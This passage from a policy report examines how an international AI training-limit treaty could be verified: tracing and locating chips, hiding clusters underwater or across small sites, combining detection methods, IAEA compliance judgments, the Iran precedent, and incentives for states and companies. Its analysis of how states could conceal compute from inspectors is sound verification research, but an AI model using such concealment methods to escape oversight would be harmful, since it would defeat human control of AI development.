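- finding existing chips that are outside the system

They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that most attention goes to chips already under monitoring and less to the search for hidden chips. Yet they expect that search to fail first as thresholds drop. A smaller site has fewer distinctive features, and more buildings resemble it.

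Their figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry using public sources. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. The remaining 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million belonging to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has located far fewer chips than it has traced to owners. The sites in its catalog of large data centers house about 3 million, or 15% of the world total. If all of those have known owners, another 12.7 million chips have a known owner but no address in the catalog.

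An untraced chip may belong to a university or a small cloud company that has never published its purchases but would declare them if a law required it, so it isn't necessarily in a secret data center. The figure for located chips is low partly because Epoch AI's catalog covers only the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that with more work, researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unexplained.

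They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous, since a million H100s could fill about 30 clusters of the size needed for the earlier 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It also assumes that publicly known owners aren't hiding any chips. A company with 500,000 traced chips could keep 50,000 of them at an address it never reports, particularly if its government asked it to. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, because sales records may still list some smuggled chips under a buyer in another country. The draft treaty estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

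Scher and Thiergart argue for concentrating on chips rather than buildings, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-speed memory used with them. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines. A secret chip factory might become feasible if thresholds fell far enough for simpler chips to be useful, but it would be larger and easier to find than a secret data center full of those chips.

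If governments tracked every new chip, searchers would mainly have to find chips sold before the agreement. There would be fewer of these as old chips failed, so the search would be most valuable in the agreement's first few years.

### How the chances change with size

The draft treaty's appendix rates how useful different methods are for finding chip clusters of various sizes. The table gives the ratings for methods used by foreign governments and international inspectors to check whether a state has hidden anything. These ratings are judgments, not probabilities. The first row shows why the smaller sizes matter under a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

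| | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
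| Black market monitoring | Not rated useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Methods that observe a site from outside lose most of their value as the site's size falls from 10,000 chips to 1,000, which agrees with Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of cooling equipment. For smaller sites, searchers depend on records and people. The high rating for whistleblowers at 100 chips seems optimistic, since a site of that size might employ only a few loyal staff. The draft treaty's reasoning is that governments would sign such a strict agreement only if fear of AI were widespread, and that more people would then be willing to report a violation.

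How small a site outsiders could reliably find depends on whether anyone is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10,000 H100s is for sites that nobody has concealed. They could not rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart, who assume an opponent prepared to spend billions of dollars, say only that searching for data centers may be effective above 50,000 chips. On either estimate, the 32,500-chip cluster in the earlier example could, if hidden, escape a search that relied on satellites and power readings.

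At the other extreme, Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. He calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". This is a serious problem for a ban on research, but a much smaller one for a limit on large training runs.

### Data centers on the seabed

Some researchers have suggested that a state could evade an agreement by putting its chips under water, where satellites can't see them. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether this would work for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They reviewed the underwater data centers that companies have built or announced and compared them with what such a run needs. They also roughly estimated the heat and noise that outsiders might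 detect, but nobody has tested these estimates at sea.

Existing projects are much smaller. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. It drew 240 kilowatts, while the hypothetical cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much. Teague and colleagues estimate that the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Power and cooling would be manageable, because submarine cables already carry far larger loads and the sea is cold.

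Repairs would be much harder. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many common faults need a technician to clean a fiber connection or unplug a part and plug it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spare parts and connections instead, but that would be expensive and slow. Teague and colleagues conclude that the project would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed.

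Once running, the cluster would be hard to detect by its heat. The warming of the water depends on the heat released and the volume of water flowing past:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

For 200 megawatts, a current of 0.17 meters per second, a width of 100 meters and mixing through 10 meters of water, the temperature rise is 200 ÷ (4 × 0.17 × 100 × 10), or about 0.3°C. Sea temperature naturally varies by 0.3–0.5°C even in relatively stable waters. In a calm lake, the rise could be 0.7°C or more, so a satellite would have a better chance of detecting it.

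Sound would help a little more. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor could hear the cluster from 5 to 20 km away. The sensor would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would probably need an underwater vehicle with sonar to identify the source, and an agreement could give them the right to use one.

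The project would be easiest to detect during construction. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables the project would need. Governments can track these ships by their radio transponders and use radar satellites to look for any that switch their transponders off. The capsules would probably come from a few large shipyards, which governments can also monitor by satellite. A cable that a state laid before the agreement began could escape notice, but repair ships might later reveal the site.

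### Ordinary buildings and scattered sites

Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or an ordinary industrial building. Technicians can reach the machines on land, and trucks arriving at a warehouse attract no attention. A site on land might be easier to detect once it was running, but a state could build it unnoticed much more easily.

Chips in an ordinary commercial data center could be even harder to find from outside. The building already has cooling equipment, a grid connection and a reason to receive servers, so a satellite would detect nothing unusual. Scher and Thiergart think AI chips will probably be too easy to hide among other computers for an agreement to rely mainly on searches of buildings. But a working business has landlords, tenants, insurers and technicians, any of whom might notice something suspicious.

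A state could instead divide a project among many small sites. Each would be harder to find, but there would be more of them. The chance of finding at least one can be calculated as in the random chip checks described earlier, with sites in place of chips.

Suppose a state splits 32,500 chips into 33 sites of about 1,000, and searchers have a 5% chance of finding each site. They have an 82% chance of finding at least one. With 325 sites of 100 chips and a 0.5% chance for each, the chance is almost the same, at 80%. Splitting the project into smaller sites helps the state only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than its size. The evidence on cooling equipment suggests that this might happen. If the chance for each 100-chip site were 0.1%, searchers would have only a 28% chance of finding at least one.

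These figures assume that the state's precautions at one site don't affect the others. But the same purchasing office or shipping company might serve all of them, so one discovery could expose every site.

### Combining the signals

No single method is reliable enough against a state that is trying to hide a data center. Suppose, using invented numbers, that satellites have a 40% chance of detecting a particular secret site, electricity records 30%, sales records 50%, and human sources 30%. If the methods are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 15%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 85%.

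The detection methods are unlikely to be independent, because a state that hides a site carefully will try to defeat all of them. The next table assumes that half of secret projects are careless and half are careful, and that each method's average chance of finding a site is the same as before.

| Method | Average | Careless project | Careful project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 40% | 70% | 10% |
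| Electricity records | 30% | 55% | 5% |
| Sales records | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Human sources | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| At least one of the four | 69% | 99% | 38% |

The overall chance drops from 85% to 69%, although no method has become worse on average. The chance of catching the careful project, which is likely to be the more dangerous one, is only 38%. In the worst case, the other three methods catch only sites that sales records would have caught anyway, and the overall chance is 50%.

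These figures also assume that inspectors follow up every alarm. If they waited until two methods agreed, they would make fewer pointless visits but miss more secret sites. An inspectorate's chance of finding secret sites therefore depends as much on how many weak leads it can pursue as on the quality of its satellites.

An inspectorate should favor spending on search methods that a state can't defeat with the same precautions. A site with its own generators and an ordinary-looking roof might escape both satellites and electricity records, so improving those two methods would add little. Neither precaution would affect sales records held in another country or the testimony of an electrician who had worked on the site and later moved abroad.

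## Judging a state's compliance and reacting in time

Inspections and searches produce evidence about particular buildings, but other governments want to know whether the state as a whole is keeping its promise. The IAEA judges this once a year. If a state is breaking its promise, the others need time to respond, and they would have much less time if it were cheating with AI chips than with uranium.

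### From evidence to a conclusion

For each state, a team of IAEA inspectors and analysts compares what the state has declared, what inspectors have found and what outside sources report. In 2025, according to Xinhua, the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

Comparing the three sources of information is useful because a government seldom controls all of them. Suppose a state declares that it has no enrichment program. A foreign supplier then reports selling 500 frequency converters, which can drive centrifuge motors, to a company in that state, and a satellite image shows a new fenced building behind the company's workshop. Either fact could have an innocent explanation, since textile mills, for example, also use frequency converters. Together they give the team a reason to ask for an explanation and, if it is unconvincing, to request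 complementary access and take samples.

The team also works out how that state could obtain material for a bomb, which the IAEA calls acquisition path analysis. A state with a reactor but no means of extracting plutonium from spent fuel would need a secret plant to extract it, so analysts look for signs of one.

According to a summary of the 2024 results by JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, the IAEA's conclusion on declared material only requires finding no sign that the state diverted any. For the broader conclusion, the IAEA must also finish looking for undeclared material and activities throughout the state and find no sign of them. Only states with an Additional Protocol receive this conclusion, and they must earn it again each year. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates has now received it for a fourth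 year. The IAEA can move states with the broader conclusion to "integrated safeguards", which usually means fewer routine inspections. By JAEA's count, 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion in 2024 were under integrated safeguards.

The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in both 2024 and 2025, with Morocco included for the first time in 2024. The number of evaluations still open rose from 61 to 63 over the same period.

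The number of states that received any conclusion rose from 175 to 179 out of 190. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* attributes the 15 missing conclusions in 2024 to an outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear activity. Four of the 15 states updated theirs in 2025, according to Elbalad News. The IAEA had given states with the old protocol a clean conclusion every year before 2024, but stopped because the old text restricts verification too much (IAEA, 2025). An AI inspectorate would need to be equally willing to admit when it doesn't know. Withholding a conclusion also doesn't have to be an accusation. The IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some declared material, but it found nothing suspicious there.

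A clean result is more reassuring when the search was more likely to find a violation. Suppose outsiders think there is a 5% chance that a state has a secret site. If a search with a 90% chance of finding such a site finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to (0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.5%. If the site would be carefully hidden and the search had only a 38% chance of finding it, as in the earlier example, the chance falls only to 3.2%. Further clean years lower it by less than repeating this calculation would suggest, because precautions that worked in one year will probably work in the next.

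### Verdicts for AI data centers

The IAEA's conclusion on declared material covers presence and use together. An AI inspectorate would have to judge them separately.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are where the register lists them | Random checks, genuine signatures, intact seals, matching shipment records | What the chips computed |
| No sign that declared chips broke the training limit | Power readings, rerun training records and accounts of chip-hours, or proof that the chips were off | Runs smaller than the measurement error |
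| No sign of undeclared clusters | Sales records that match the register, searches, visits to suspicious buildings, reports from informants | Small or carefully hidden sites |
| No conclusion | Lost signals, refused visits or missing records | Everything at the affected sites |
| Violation | Undeclared clusters, falsified records or a large run that nobody authorized | Often the purpose of the work |

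The second verdict should include an estimate of how much computation could have gone undetected. At the site with 100,000 H100s discussed earlier, a 10% error in the accounts could hide about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each quarter. Inspectors could certify that no run much larger than that had taken place there, but they could not certify compliance with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether inspectors must prove a violation before governments can act. The nuclear model agreement doesn't require proof. Its paragraph 19 allows the IAEA's Board to report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". An AI agreement needs the same rule even more, because an operator can destroy the evidence of a training run by deleting files.

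Judging compliance once a year would be too slow, since a state could complete four 90-day runs between judgments. The inspectorate could still publish a full evaluation of each state every year, but it would have to judge the largest sites weekly or even daily.

### What the detection record supports

No state is publicly known to have diverted a significant quantity of declared material from a facility while the IAEA was inspecting it. Iraq planned to do so in 1990, when it started a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards, but the Gulf War stopped the work. This record may mean that inspections deter diversion, that governments wanting a bomb prefer to build secret plants, or both.

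The IAEA has a much worse record of finding secret plants. Baker found that inspections under comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although other governments discovered the weapons programs behind those facilities, or the states abandoned the programs, before any produced a bomb. He found no known major failure where an Additional Protocol was also in force, but his review ended in 2023 and covered at most a few known attempts at serious violations.

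A perfect detection record over so few cases is weak evidence that inspections work reliably. Suppose three states had tried to cheat and inspectors had caught all three. A system with only a 37% chance of catching each cheat would still catch all three about one time in 20, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. The record would also leave out any fourth state that had cheated without being caught.

The Protocol has had at least one success, in South Korea. In 2004, after the Protocol took effect there, the government disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. South Korea cooperated, so the case is weak evidence of how the Protocol would work against a government determined to hide something.

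Verdicts can also come very late. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025) assessed that three undeclared locations were part of a structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. More than 20 years later, inspectors still had uranium particles and other evidence to work with.

### From a finding to the Security Council

When inspectors find a problem that a state won't resolve, the IAEA's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member countries can vote on whether the state is in non-compliance. The Board can demand corrections and withdraw IAEA assistance. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of its five permanent members can veto them.

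Iran has been through this process twice.

| Step | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| The Board finds non-compliance | September 2005 | June 2025 |
| The Board reports Iran to the Security Council | February 2006 | September 2026 |
| The Council responds with sanctions | December 2006 | No response by mid-November 2026 |

Even when the process worked, it took 15 months to get from the finding to the first sanctions. The second time, the IAEA Board took almost that long just to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Its resolution of 12 June 2025, which followed years of questions, cited Iran's failure to explain uranium particles at undeclared locations, to account for nuclear material and contaminated equipment, and to provide early design information under modified Code 3.1. Reporting Iran to the Council required another vote, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes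 resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That resolution passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it.

Russia and China then blocked the Council's response. The day after the vote, they opposed reviving the committee that oversees sanctions on Iran, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later they vetoed a one-year extension for the committee's panel of experts. The committee had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, called the Board's resolution "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

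Diplomats had tried to solve the veto problem in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under its "snapback" procedure, a party to the deal could notify the Security Council of serious non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Russia and China dispute that the procedure was valid and treat the sanctions as ended, which shows that automatic rules can get around a veto without making powerful governments enforce the result.

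The veto problem would be worse for AI. In Iran's case, two permanent members protected a partner. An AI agreement that sent violations to the Security Council would be weakest against China and the United States, the states that matter most, because each could veto action against itself.

### What inspectors lost in Iran

Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's finding of June 2025. The Israeli attacks lasted from 13 to 24 June, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June, according to a later IAEA report. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, and Iran suspended cooperation.

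Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each, which is why reports describe it as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The whereabouts of this stock are unknown, as are those of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

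Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the bombing in June 2025. Afterward they no longer knew whether the uranium was still in the same containers, under rubble or in another building. If Iran let them back in, they would have to find the containers and measure everything again. Even a careful measurement might not show whether anyone had taken uranium. If inspectors found 430 kg of the original 440.9 kg, the missing 10.9 kg could have been taken, or it could have leaked during the bombing. The IAEA says it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but nobody has checked.

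Inspectors regained some access for a while, and in November 2025 the IAEA reported that they had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The Board then passed a resolution pressing Iran for information about its uranium, and Iran canceled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In February 2026, Iran told the agency in a letter that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). A second war began on 28 February, and IAEA verification in Iran under the safeguards agreement stopped after that date, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group.

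In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that ended hostilities and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal. According to i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time*, Iran would leave its nuclear program unchanged during the talks. Nobody could verify this while inspectors were shut out. The two sides would also agree on what to do with the enriched uranium, at a minimum diluting it in Iran under IAEA "supervision". President Trump said this meant "100% inspection", which Iranian officials denied. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi argued in JNS's *Grossi* (2026) that the agency could not supervise without inspecting. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by listing where inspectors may go and what they may do there.

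The final deal never came, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described diplomacy as stalled even after American and Iranian officials met in September. That month inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor, but Iran kept them out of its other facilities. On 13 November, Grossi reported that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) adds that inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced shortly before the first war. Iran has told the agency that inspections can't resume until the American military threat ends.

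The strikes gained time by destroying or badly damaging Iran's three enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of the uranium as a result. As The Business Times points out, military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as legal cover. A government that expects a critical report to lead to an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out.

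A comparable gap in inspections at a data center would be harder to repair. Nearly 17 months passed between the end of the first war in Iran and mid-November 2026, long enough for 100,000 H100s to complete 17 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, one after another. Inspectors who returned could recount the chips, but they could not reconstruct which runs had taken place.

### How much warning chips would give

A state that expels nuclear inspectors still has work to do before it has a bomb. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and had spent fuel ready for plutonium extraction, but it did not conduct its first nuclear test until October 2006. Iran would have to recover its uranium, enrich it further, turn it into metal and make the other parts of a weapon. A state with a working data center, however, could start a forbidden training run the day the inspectors left, if it had already prepared the data and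 software.

The table shows how quickly governments could react to such a run while inspectors were still present. It assumes that the state starts the run immediately after a check and that the next check always detects it. Inspectors then take ten days to rule out innocent explanations, and governments take seven days to agree on a response, which is extremely fast compared with the Iranian case. The run uses 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 90 days on 32,500 H100s or 29 days on 100,000.

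| | Monthly checks | Weekly checks | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Day 30 | Day 7 | Day 1 |
| Inspectors confirm the violation | Day 40 | Day 17 | Day 11 |
| Governments agree on a response | Day 47 | Day 24 | Day 18 |
| Time left with 32,500 H100s | 43 days | 66 days | 72 days |
| Time left with 100,000 H100s | None | 5 days | 11 days |

For the 90-day run, replacing monthly checks with weekly ones gives 23 more days to act. Continuous monitoring adds only six more, because most of the remaining delay is the 17 days spent confirming the violation and deciding what to do. Cutting those 17 days to eight would save more time than moving from weekly checks to continuous monitoring. At the larger site, monthly checks are too slow to be useful, and even continuous monitoring leaves less than two weeks to act.

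Checking more often also compensates for unreliable checks. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of detecting the run, independently of the others. With monthly checks, two take place early enough for governments to respond before day 90, and there is a 25% chance that both miss the run. With weekly checks, ten take place early enough, and the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.1%.

Governments have less time than the table suggests, because stopping a run partway would not erase the training already done. Developers save the model at intervals, so on day 47 the state would have a copy with 52% of the planned training. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, half the computing today achieves about as much as the full amount would have about eight months ago. The state could also move the saved copy and continue training elsewhere.

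A state can withdraw from the NPT with three months' notice. If an AI agreement copied that rule, a state could announce its withdrawal, expel the inspectors and finish the 90-day run by the time its withdrawal took effect. It would be breaking the agreement throughout, but other governments might spend those months trying to persuade it to stay.

### Ways to lengthen the warning

The most dependable way to gain time is to limit how much computing one site can do. With 10,000 H100s, the same run would take about 293 days, so even monthly checks would leave 246 days after governments had agreed on a response. The limit would also have to cover linked sites. Companies that have already built much larger data centers would object.

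Another option is to ensure that operators must refit their equipment before they can start training. The draft treaty's limit on connection speeds could do this if operators had to remove the fast network parts from chips that only serve customers. A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 eight-chip servers. If refitting each server took one technician half an hour, 50 technicians on shift around the clock would need about five days. Inspectors could also detect the new parts arriving. This delay will shrink as developers learn to train over slower connections.

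Governments could also agree on their first response in advance. If a site's monitoring signal disappeared without explanation, the operator would have to switch off the affected halls within a day and keep them off until inspectors had checked them. The shutdown would not have to wait for a council to meet. False alarms would be expensive but perhaps affordable. At the earlier rental price of $2 an hour, six two-day false alarms a year would cost the owner of 100,000 H100s about $58 million, or 3.3% of a year's possible rent. An honest operator would probably comply, but a government that had decided to break the agreement would ignore the order. Even then, others would at least know within a day that something was seriously wrong.

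Only a control inside the chips could keep working after a state expelled the inspectors. For example, a chip might stop working unless it received a new cryptographically signed permit every two weeks, and the inspectorate would stop issuing permits to a state that shut it out. Ansari's survey rated a related idea, in which several governments approve each large run, as speculative. The state would still have the chips and could try to remove the control, so the extra warning time would last only until it succeeded. Many governments would also refuse to run their data centers on permits that a foreign body could withhold, particularly if hospitals or banks depended on the same chips.

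## Getting states and firms to accept inspection, and paying for it

A government that refuses to seek foreign permission to run its data centers may still admit inspectors if it gets something in return. Most states accepted nuclear inspection as part of such a deal. A similar deal is harder to design for computing, because the two countries with the most AI chips are among the five that the NPT exempts from full inspection.

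### What states got for admitting nuclear inspectors

In the 1960s, American officials feared that nuclear weapons would spread quickly. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a document in which US defense secretary Robert McNamara named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were worried enough about proliferation to work together on the NPT in the middle of the Cold War.

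Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspection gets access to civil nuclear technology. In Article VI, the weapon states promise to negotiate toward disarmament. The inspected state also gets inspectors' conclusions about its neighbors, which matter most to a government that would build a bomb only if a neighbor did. Suppliers have leverage too, because Article III bars them from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply.

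The five weapon states face much easier terms. Each decides which of its plants to offer for inspection, and the IAEA chooses a few of them to inspect. According to *Case Study*, von Knebel's informal history of safeguards, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept inspection only of specified items.

West Germany and Japan complained in the 1960s that inspection would burden their nuclear industries while American competitors escaped it. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open American civil plants to the IAEA. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so inspection could not keep it from getting them, but the offer made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier for others to sign. Von Knebel similarly concludes that a country like the United States can, by signing, persuade others that inspection won't make them less competitive.

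### Why the bargain has to change for chips

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). GPUs are the most common type of AI chip. An agreement that exempted both countries would leave about 90% of this capacity uninspected. The NPT could exempt the existing nuclear-weapon states from inspection because its main purpose was to prevent new ones, but an agreement on large training runs has to restrain the countries already in the lead.

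Inspection of AI data centers would fall most heavily on the strongest parties, the reverse of nuclear safeguards. A state with few AI chips would have little to declare and would receive reports on the two countries with the most. It could still object that the agreement preserved the leaders' advantage, since they would keep their data centers while everyone else promised not to catch up.

Some proposals would give those states a reason to join. Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* suggests a deal in which countries such as the United States and China share some of their AI technology with the rest of the world. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant.

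Belfield argues that the threat of losing access to chips would stay effective because they become outdated too quickly to be worth stockpiling. Many steps in making advanced chips also depend on only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that the plan could look as unequal as the NPT and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

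Chips are also a poor reward for a country that can't use them. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. Users elsewhere often have to choose between a foreign cloud service and a small model that anyone can download. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering an alternative pushes users toward smuggled hardware and unmonitored providers. Subsidizing the use of monitored cloud computing would keep more of them where auditors can see them. The subsidy would probably also be worth more to a poor country than permission to buy 10,000 chips, because the country would need a power supply and engineers to run them.

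These rewards mean little to the United States, which already has the technology. China might accept inspection if the United States ended its export controls on chips, but Washington would then give up one of its main advantages. Verified restraint is something each country can get only from the other, and it was the basis of the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow.

### Two rivals inspecting each other

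Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles themselves rather than asking the IAEA to do it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the later START and New START treaties, each side declared the number, type and location of the weapons the treaty limited, and the other sent inspectors to check, according to Baker. Baker found no known major failure to detect a violation under these treaties. The few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile, were discovered.

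This arrangement suits the United States and China because they would inspect each other, and neither would have to rely on staff from dozens of other countries. If one government caught the other cheating, it could resume its own large training runs instead of depending on the Security Council, where both have vetoes, for enforcement. Resuming them would be a serious penalty, but it would also end the agreement.

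The missile treaties offer precedents for inspecting privately owned sites and equipment kept abroad. Soviet inspectors lived near a missile plant in Magna, Utah, that belonged to the Hercules company. The United States had based INF missiles in five West European countries, so it signed an agreement with their governments to let Soviet inspectors in. Inspecting an American company's data center in Norway would similarly require Norway's consent.

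The difference in computing capacity is harder to handle. The Cold War superpowers had roughly comparable nuclear arsenals, but the United States has about five times China's GPU cluster performance. An equal ceiling would require American companies to give up far more, while a proportional one would keep China behind the United States.

Even the inspection schedule would be disputed. New START allowed each side up to 18 visits a year. Suppose the United States had 250 large AI sites and China had 50. With 50 visits each, American inspectors could see every Chinese site once a year, but Chinese inspectors could see only a fifth of the American sites. Chinese inspectors would need 250 visits for equal coverage, which the US Congress might find hard to accept.

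The recent record is also discouraging. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China has never joined a treaty that lets foreign inspectors count its nuclear weapons.

Mutual inspection also becomes harder to manage as more countries acquire frontier-scale hardware. If ten states each want to inspect the other nine, they need 90 sets of visits, while a common inspectorate would need only ten. It would also spare smaller states the cost of training their own inspectors.

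Argentina and Brazil combine mutual and international inspection. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects both countries. The United States and China could start by visiting each other's data centers, then admit an international inspectorate once other countries had significant numbers of AI chips.

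### Winning over the companies

Private companies own most of the hardware, and their opposition can defeat a treaty. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The convention still has no formal inspection process. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that the Soviet Union had earlier violated the convention in secret until defectors exposed the program.

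American chemical manufacturers, by contrast, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors. They had helped shape its procedures. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so they could have lost customers if the United States had stayed out.

AI companies would need a similar commercial reason to cooperate. Under Belfield's plan, a government would let a company concentrate large numbers of advanced chips only if the company accepted oversight. Belfield expects such rules to affect only five to ten very large companies, which would probably prefer one set of international requirements to a dozen national ones. The rules would have to bind competitors at the same time, because a company that had to interrupt its work for inspectors while its rivals carried on would have good reason to lobby for repeal.

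### The case against an IAEA for AI

Some critics doubt that any of these incentives would be enough. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act collectively against a global danger only after they agree that it is credible and agree on what it is. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the danger of nuclear weapons plain. Stewart wrote that nobody had yet shown a credible way AI could destroy the world.

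Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing new models will produce evidence about particular dangers. This is only a partial answer, because two governments can agree that AI is dangerous while one worries about large training runs and the other about terrorists using a published model. Counting chips would help with the first danger but do little about the second.

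Stewart also objected that private companies dominate AI and that the technology is intangible, according to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*. Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible but points out that training one takes physical chips and electricity. If the trend he cites continues, the largest training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power.

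Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object more broadly to the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and that nobody can control its ingredients for long. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works because a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips are the closest AI equivalent, but smugglers evade the controls on them, Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.

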